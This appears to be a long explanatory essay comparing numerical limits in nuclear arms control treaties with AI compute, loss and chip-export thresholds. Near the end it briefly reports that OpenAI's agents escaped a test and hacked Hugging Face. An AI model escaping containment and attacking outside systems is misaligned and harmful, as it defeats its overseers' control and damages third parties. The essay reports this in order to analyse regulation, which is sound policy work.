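The result was close to what Mustin wanted. When the two countries signed START I on 31 July 1991, each made a political declaration outside the treaty. Each promised to announce every year how many nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 km it planned to deploy, and to keep that number at or below 880. The declarations did not provide for inspections. The ceiling was higher than the Navy's entire planned purchase of nuclear Tomahawks, so the United States would not have had to give up any.

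The limit mattered much less after September 1991, when George Bush announced that the United States would remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps in October. These were also political commitments without inspections. Both governments were apparently willing to give up the deployments but not to let the other side search their ships.

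### Conventional warheads on ballistic missiles

Under START, a ballistic missile's reentry vehicle counted whether or not its weapon was nuclear. The Federation of American Scientists commentary calls this a conscious American decision to close a loophole, since a country might otherwise have exempted some missiles from the limits by declaring them conventional.

New START also counted each conventional reentry vehicle as one warhead. But if a missile carried at least one nuclear reentry vehicle, non-nuclear objects beside it, such as decoys and ballast, did not count. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that these objects were not nuclear. A missile with four conventional reentry vehicles counted as four warheads, while one with a single nuclear reentry vehicle and three pieces of ballast counted as one. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials commentary,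 neither side saw a military use for mixing nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on one missile.

The issue became practical in 2006, when the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on two Trident II missiles aboard each of 12 submarines, for a total of 24 missiles with up to four warheads each. The Pentagon wanted to be able to hit a target such as a terrorist meeting anywhere in the world within about an hour, without using a nuclear weapon.

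Opponents in Congress worried that Russia could mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear attack, because the missiles would come from the same submarines as nuclear ones and look the same on radar. Vladimir Putin warned that May that such a launch could provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Supporters replied that the United States could notify Russia in advance and that a few missiles would not look like a first strike. Congress refused to fund deployment.

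Counting conventional missiles toward a treaty's limits addresses the danger that a country could quickly rearm them with nuclear warheads, because the country gains no extra room under the limits by calling a missile conventional. It does not reduce the danger that a conventional launch will be mistaken for a nuclear one, since a Russian radar operator would see the same missile regardless of how the treaty counted it.

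How much of the warhead limit the conventional missiles would have used depended on the treaty. START I attributed eight warheads to every Trident II, so the 24 missiles would have counted as 192 warheads even though they carried at most 96. Under New START they would have counted as no more than 96, or about 6 percent of the limit of 1,550. Critics fairly objected that counting conventional warheads penalized a country for replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones, since each conventional warhead left room for one fewer nuclear warhead, but the penalty was modest for a force as small as the one proposed in 2006.

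### The New START conversion dispute

START I had counted missile tubes even when they were empty. The United States wanted to use two old missile submarines to transport combat swimmers, and American negotiators said the converted submarines would be unable to launch missiles. Each submarine still counted as 16 launchers and 160 warheads until the United States eliminated its tubes by the treaty's procedures. The Soviet Union could also ask twice a year to see each submarine's open tubes.

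New START let a country remove launchers and bombers from the count by converting them so that they could not use the relevant nuclear weapons. The United States did this by disabling launch equipment in 56 Trident tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and removing equipment that 41 B-52H bombers needed to use nuclear weapons. In February 2018 it declared a total of 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed.

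Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons. It considered the changes reversible and continued to count all 97. It also counted four silos that the United States had reclassified as training silos, and calculated that the United States exceeded the limit by 101. Russia complained about the conversions again when it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

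The United States answered that it had followed the treaty's procedures and had shown Russian inspectors the results. It argued that the treaty required the converted items to be unable to use nuclear weapons, but did not require the changes to be irreversible.

Both readings are plausible because "incapable" does not specify how much work it should take to undo a conversion. A tube without working launch equipment cannot fire a missile today, but a shipyard may be able to replace the equipment. In 2024, members of Congress proposed making some of the converted B-52s nuclear again once the treaty expired, which supports the Russian view that the changes were reversible. The proposal would show that the United States broke the treaty only if the treaty required conversions to be permanent.

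The dispute mostly concerned reserve capacity. The United States declared 652 deployed missiles and bombers in February 2018. Adding the 41 B-52Hs would have brought the total to 693, still below the limit of 700. The empty Trident tubes would have counted only towards the limit of 800. The two governments had not announced a settlement when the treaty expired in February 2026.

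## Proving a value near the limit and settling disputes

The dispute over converted missile tubes lasted for years, partly because "incapable" had no numerical definition. Numerical limits also cause disputes when a weapon is close to the limit and each side has only its own estimate. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how to calculate the value and whose figure would apply during a dispute.

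### Calculating throw-weight

Under START I, a missile's throw-weight depended on what it had carried in flight tests. If its last stage released the reentry vehicles, throw-weight was the weight of that stage and everything on it, including unused propellant, at the moment of the first release. The official value for an existing type was the largest demonstrated in any flight test.

For a new type, the official value also could not be lower than the most the missile could carry 11,000 km, or 9,500 km for a submarine missile. The owner calculated this itself, but the State Department's text of the protocol lists the assumptions it had to make:

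- The Earth is a sphere and does not rotate.
- The reentry vehicle meets no air resistance.
- Every stage starts with a full load of propellant and leaves no more than 1 percent unburned, or 2 percent for liquid fuel.
- The distance runs along the ground, from the launch point to where a reentry vehicle would land if the missile released it as soon as the last main engine stopped.

A real ICBM can fly farther east than west, because the Earth's rotation gives it extra speed. Assuming a non-rotating Earth left the engineers no favourable direction to choose. The propellant rule stopped them from lowering the result by assuming half-empty tanks. These assumptions are unrealistic, but two teams starting with the same missile should have reached almost the same answer.

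The first seven test flights of a new type usually did not count, which left developers some room to experiment. But an early flight counted if its throw-weight exceeded the largest in later tests by more than 20 percent or 250 kg, whichever was less. For example, if the largest throw-weight in later tests was 1,200 kg, an early flight counted only if its throw-weight was above 1,440 kg.

Each country rounded its values to the nearest 50 kg, which avoided arguments over a few kilograms but slightly loosened the 21 percent cap on growth. Read literally, the protocol let a missile with an initial throw-weight of 1,000 kg fly with 1,220 kg, because its owner would have declared 1,200 kg.

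If the other side disputed a declared value, that value stayed in force until the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission resolved the dispute. A country that had declared too low a figure would therefore have had little reason to resolve it quickly.

### Test data and container sizes

To check the other side's figures, a country needed data from that side's test flights. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing country had 65 days to hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast. It also had to explain how to read the channels that showed the missile's acceleration, the separation of its stages and the release of its reentry vehicles. The tapes could not be used without the right machine, so each side had to let the other acquire its playback equipment and had to provide training and spare parts for it.

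Analysts could use these data to estimate a missile's weight, since mass equals thrust divided by acceleration. Suppose a last-stage engine has a thrust of 5,000 newtons, and the tapes show the stage accelerating at 4.0 metres per second squared just before the first release. Ignoring gravity, the stage and its load have a mass of 5,000 / 4.0 = 1,250 kg. The testing country normally had to give the acceleration to a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. An error of that size would change the estimate by about 30 kg. The analysts would have to work out the thrust themselves, because the testing country did not have to explain the channels that showed it.

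Inspectors on the ground had a simpler rule. A missile base is full of crates, vehicles and sheds, and no host wants foreign officers to open all of them. The negotiators therefore let inspectors examine a container only if it was large enough to hold an object of a listed size. The US State Department's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* gives these figures for ordinary inspections:

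| Country inspected | Missile | Length (m) | Diameter (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trident I and Poseidon | 4.1 | 1.88 |
| United States | Minuteman II and III | 6.3 | 1.68 |
| Soviet Union | SS-25 | 7.4 | 1.80 |
| Russia (added later) | Topol-M | 6.9 | 1.86 |

The lengths are much shorter than complete missiles, presumably so that a country could not hide a detached first stage. If inspectors at an American base found a crate whose interior was 5 m long and 1.75 m wide, they would not be allowed to open it, because it would be too narrow for the Trident entry and too short for the Minuteman one. They could settle this with a tape measure, without knowing what was in the crate.

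### Defining a cruise missile's range

SALT II defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the flight path as projected onto the Earth's surface. A country therefore could not shorten a missile's official range by ending its tests early. The agreed statements on cruise missiles in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* do not define "standard design mode", so the parties could still have disagreed about the speed and altitude to assume.

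A single flight of more than 600 km was enough for a missile, and every missile of its type, to count as capable of that range. A shorter-range version was exempt only if it looked different from the outside. No number of short flights could prove that a missile was unable to fly farther.

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) has a very similar definition of a cruise missile and the same fuel-exhaustion test for the range of new ground-launched types, but its lower range limit is 500 km instead of 600 km. For new ballistic missiles, the treaty uses the longest range tested.

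The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, but engineers often test missiles for ships and aircraft from land. The negotiators therefore allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land, provided the missile was not meant to be deployed on land. This exception became central to the dispute over Russia's 9M729.

### The 9M729

The United States first raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. It gave its fullest account in late 2018 in ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. According to Coats, Russia secretly began developing the missile by about the mid-2000s and finished testing it by 2015. It first flew the missile "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, as if it were meant for a ship or aircraft, and then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Russia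 was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, which Coats thought was meant as cover.

The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains that a missile already tested to the longer range broke the treaty as soon as Russia put it on a mobile ground launcher. Keeping the flights from that launcher short did not make them legal. Each test might have looked legal by itself, so the American case depended on showing that both sets of tests involved the same missile.

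Russia denied any violation and asked for more information, which Coats saw as an attempt to learn how the United States had detected the tests. Coats said Russia acknowledged the missile only after Washington published the missile's Russian designation in late 2017. Russia then said the missile could not reach the prohibited ranges.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian military displayed the 9M729's launcher and container to journalists and foreign attachés near Moscow. American officials stayed away, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, commander of Russia's missile and artillery troops, gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km (reported in TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*).

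General Matveyevsky compared the 9M729 with an older missile, the 9M728, which Russia said could fly 490 km. Janes reports that both had the same engine, booster and fuel load. The 9M729's container was 53 cm longer, which Matveyevsky attributed to a more powerful warhead and a better guidance system. The heavier warhead supposedly reduced the range by 10 km.

This is a plausible explanation for a longer missile with a slightly shorter range, but the visitors could not check it. They saw a container and a cutaway diagram, neither of which proves how much fuel the missile holds or how quickly its engine burns it. The range Russia gave, 480 km, was also so close to the limit that a true range just 5 percent longer would have made the missile illegal.

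The display also left the American allegation about the fixed launcher unanswered. Matveyevsky said that every surface-to-surface missile other than ICBMs tested at the site in 2008–2014 had flown less than the treaty's limit. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wrote in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) that it was unclear whether this included naval missiles. But he considered it a very strong statement and thought the United States should say explicitly whether it was false, though he expected American officials to repeat their talking points instead.

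Podvig's criticism was fair, because the United States had not published the flight data that the public needed to verify its charge. It probably wanted to protect its sources. The other government had offered a demonstration, but the demonstration did not address the charge.

Better evidence emerged only after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a senior Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. A military source said one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 km. Reuters also reviewed pictures of debris marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 km from Russian territory, and Jeffrey Lewis found the parts consistent with that missile.

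The debris is strong evidence that the missile can now fly well beyond 500 km, unless Russia launched it from Belarus, which is closer to the village. It doesn't completely prove the American account of the earlier tests, since Russia could have modified the missile after 2019. But a range of 1,200 km is two and a half times the Russian figure, and the simplest explanation is that the missile could always fly much farther than Russia said.

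### Measurement error and the 150-kiloton limit

In the 9M729 dispute, the United States alleged a range far over the limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 led to a different kind of dispute, because good-faith measurements of a legal explosion could fall above or below the limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They observed the limit from 1976 but did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

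van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the number rose during the negotiations. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Richard Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal to 150 because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three levels, so ease of measurement probably did not decide the matter.

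Seismologists estimated a test's yield from the size of the waves it sent through the Earth, using a formula of this kind:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + correction for the test site

The constants A and B came mostly from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The rock under the Soviet sites absorbs less, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. The same effect made an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 look like 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula.

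In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel agreed that the estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction. To avoid missing a violation, it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. The smaller correction made false accusations more likely.

#### A worked example

American officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that if a test had a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. For a test estimated at 180 kilotons, the table compares this method with one accurate to within a factor of 1.3, assuming that errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

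| | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error range around an estimate of 180 kt | 90–360 kt | 138–234 kt |
| Chance that a 150 kt test would give an estimate of at least 180 kt | About 30% | About 9% |
| Estimate that a 150 kt test would exceed only one time in 40 | 300 kt | 195 kt |

Both error ranges include 150 kilotons, so neither estimate proves a violation. If a country conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, the less accurate method would estimate about six of them at 180 kilotons or more.

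Averaging more tests reduces only random error. With 20 tests, a factor-of-two uncertainty shrinks to a factor of about 1.17. But if the site correction is wrong and makes every estimate 25 percent too high, tests at the 150-kiloton limit will average around 188 kilotons, with an error range of about 161 to 219. The whole range is above the limit, even though every test was legal. An uncertain site correction is more dangerous than scattered readings because extra data can make a false charge look stronger.

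#### American allegations

The Carter administration privately protested apparent violations, and the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300.

According to van der Vink and Paine, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of appearing to be above 600. A country that planned to cheat could not count on measurement error working in its favour.

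In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the incorrect charges of Soviet violations on a failure to allow properly for the geology of the two countries' test sites. With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but only within the expected scatter of the estimates. In 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge to say that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

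Van der Vink and Paine accuse the Reagan administration of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted such a ban, but their technical case does not depend on the accusation. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests, and a station in Norway had recorded a suitable seismic wave from four of them. All four readings agreed with the published yields to within 30 percent. The sample is small and the yields were the Soviet Union's own figures, but the agreement suggests that seismic methods were accurate to much better than a factor of two.

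#### Slight breaches and on-site measurement

The negotiators expected some tests to exceed the limit, because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly. The two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not be a violation, though either could ask for consultations about them. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the full understanding, which gives no figure for "slight". The understanding covered bombs that exploded more powerfully than planned, but left open what to do when one country's instruments overestimated the yield of the other's test.

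Ronald Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic readings with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushed it. They calculated the yield from how quickly the cable shortened. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but it required careful preparation. Near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

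In 1988 the United States invited Soviet scientists to watch CORRTEX measure an American test in Nevada. It reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to violate the limit. American officials said that the true yield was below the limit, and the Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans considered unreliable, had measured 140. The CORRTEX readings were above the limit by well within the method's stated error, so they did not establish a violation. Even a more accurate instrument could not remove this uncertainty for tests close to the limit.

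The new 1990 protocol provided for on-site yield measurement, alongside seismic monitoring, of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and for on-site inspection of tests planned to exceed 35 kilotons. Both thresholds are far below the 150-kiloton limit, so a country could not avoid scrutiny by announcing a test just under it.

### What the commissions could decide

None of the treaty commissions could rule against a party. SALT II directed the Standing Consultative Commission to "consider" questions about compliance, and each side provided information voluntarily. The commission could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed.

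The commission worked reasonably well when both sides accepted the same facts. By 1976 the Soviet Union was behind in dismantling the old ICBM launchers it had to give up in exchange for new submarine missiles. Its delegates admitted in the commission that 41 were late, before the Americans complained. The Heritage Foundation reports that the Soviets expected to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more missile submarines on sea trials until then. The State Department later said that they had done both.

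The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission had a harder dispute to settle, because Russia denied the basic facts about the 9M729 missile. The United States called a meeting in November 2016, but the two sides made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A second meeting in December 2017 did not settle it either.

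START's commission was more useful for keeping the technical rules up to date. The parties could use it to change the protocols without amending the treaty, as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". They extended the deadline for telemetry tapes from 50 days to 65 and added the Topol-M to the inspectors' size list. A list published by the US Defense Department includes other agreements on satellite receivers and the waters within five kilometres of submarine bases. Raising the 21 percent cap on throw-weight would have required an amendment, because it would have changed what each side could build.

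After the Soviet Union broke up, START had five parties instead of two, and not all of them signed every agreement. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Agreements*, a government that had not signed could accept an agreement by sending the others a diplomatic note within 30 days of receiving the text.

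## Setting numerical thresholds for AI models and chips

American analysts needed Soviet test data to check a missile's throw-weight. An AI developer can calculate training compute before training begins, from two numbers in its own plans. The usual approximation for a language model is:

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the weights. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

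Someone outside the company could estimate the same figure from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, though a real training run might achieve only 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the invented model in 26 days. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) assumes that an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which it describes as optimistic. At that price, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $12.5 million and 10²⁶ about $125 million.

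### The lines at the end of 2026

| Training operations | Rule | Status | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Proposed | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Proposed | Prohibition |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | In force | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports |
| 10²⁵ | Draft US federal bill | Proposed | Regulation as a frontier model |
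| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety information and incident reports |
| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties similar to California's |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

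The EU amended the Act in 2026, apparently without changing the compute threshold. The amendment described in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which are a separate part of the law. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation to reflect better algorithms or "increased hardware efficiency". Heim objected to the second reason because a more efficient chip makes 10²⁵ operations cheaper but does not change what a developer can achieve with them.

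California's law also sets a revenue threshold. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about it before release and report serious safety incidents, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The New York legislature's original bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

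The United States has no federal compute threshold for AI models. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since drafted a bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

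These laws all require disclosure or precautions, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, has drafted a prohibition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans all new training above 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover training a similar model from scratch.

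The draft also prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden group that obeyed the chip limit could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

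### A measure of what goes in

Range and payload describe what a missile can do, whereas training compute describes what a developer put into a model. A compute threshold is therefore more like a limit on a missile's propellant than a limit on its range. (This comparison is an inference from how the two kinds of rule work.)

A propellant limit would work fairly well for missiles, because the physics relating fuel to range is the same today as it was in 1987. AI developers, however, can make up for less training compute with better algorithms, better data or a different mix of training methods, and these substitutes improve every year.

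*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 10²⁶ / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured much slower progress. They trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more so. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

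| Years later | Compute needed if efficiency rises sixfold a year | Compute needed if it rises 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The model falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months at the faster rate and after more than three and a half years at the slower rate.

Both estimates may be right about what they measured. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one change to a model's design saves about 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four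 times more efficient at 10²⁵. Large developers also have unpublished methods and data. The faster figure is therefore probably more accurate for the models that governments want to control, but no single rate applies to every developer.

A regulator that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of capability could lower the threshold every year. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall below 5 × 10²³ within three years, where it would cover many small developers. A regulator that wants to watch only the most advanced models might instead have to raise the threshold as the leading companies use more compute. Heim thought it was not obvious that thresholds needed adjusting for better algorithms. Officials would have to choose between these aims before deciding how to adjust the threshold, if at all.

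If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² in about two years and seven months, so anyone could train it without approval. To slow this improvement, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement restricts research into better training methods, and they propose to enforce the restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Compliance would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, since a few researchers can develop an algorithm in an ordinary office.

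A developer can also use more computation after training, by letting the model work on each problem for longer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving even when they use far more computation on a task than they did in training. None of the thresholds in the table counts computation used after training. An AI version of the missile regime's trade-off rule would consider how well a model could perform with much more of it. Officials have no equivalent of the Breguet range equation to calculate this, so they would have to test the model, and Tillman expects this kind of scaling to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

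Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the models' training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). AI companies normally keep these numbers secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a competitive downside.

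This is strong evidence against relying on a 10²⁶ line alone, because some of the models it was presumably meant to cover are below it. The evidence is incomplete, though, because "most" doesn't rule out that the company's largest models are above the line. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations.

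In the forum discussion, which was mainly about international agreements, a user called backslashN pointed out that many proposals depend on monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous and a secret project is easier to hide. The commenter who made the guess about Mythos and Fable replied that the effect on these proposals depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If a model at Fable's level originally took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, a copycat would still need 10²⁶ operations. These numbers are guesses, but the commenter is right that a lower requirement does not make monitoring useless, though inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

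McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶ compute threshold for a failure of California's law. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's statement that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The compute threshold may not have been the reason, because most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The state may have meant that the hack did too little harm, in which case a lower compute threshold would not have helped. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

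### Pretraining loss as an alternative

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A company would not train a model below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is a better threshold than compute in one respect, because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger training runs.

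OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The faster decline does not show whether more compute or better methods caused it.

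*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes another METR study that is more informative about the cause. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but its size is much less certain. Their estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they found most informative.

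Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki for Anthropic. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures behind this objection:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
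|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit but o3 would not have, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the capability index. A limit on loss could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be more dangerous. And a company could change its measured loss by formatting the test differently. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves. An agreement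 would need a common test text, which the companies would have to keep out of their training data.

### American limits on chips

The United States has used numerical thresholds for AI chips since October 2022, long enough to see how a manufacturer responds. The Commerce Department's first rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, found by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation
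- a connection to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second

Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a company from changing the score by quoting the chip's speed for shorter or longer numbers. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the department evidently set the threshold to include this chip.

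Nvidia then designed versions that met only one of the two conditions. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications and gives speeds in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
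| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 were as fast as the A100 and H100 at calculation and slower only at exchanging data with other chips. Slower data exchange hinders training, because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 on 2,048 H800s. Like the missiles designed to fly just under 300 km, these chips were legal to sell and still very useful to the buyer.

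In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. It also began to control chips with lower scores if they packed enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips into an equally powerful machine. The lowest tier of controls began at a score of 2,400 with a performance density of at least 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

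Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about 1.3 percent below the first threshold. Its density was about 2.9 (2,368 / 814 square millimetres), below the second threshold. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Although the H20 was weak for training, its fast memory made it well suited to running trained models, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Computation at use has since become more important.

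In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, but it allowed sales that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its policy to review exports of more powerful chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip's processing score was below 21,000 and its memory speed was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which is far above the 2023 threshold, qualifies for this review.

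The department needed only a year to close the gap that had allowed exports of the A800 and H800. Members of the missile regime took longer to agree on a definition of range because every government had to accept it. A national rule is easier to fix than an international agreement, but also easier to relax, as the 2026 change shows.

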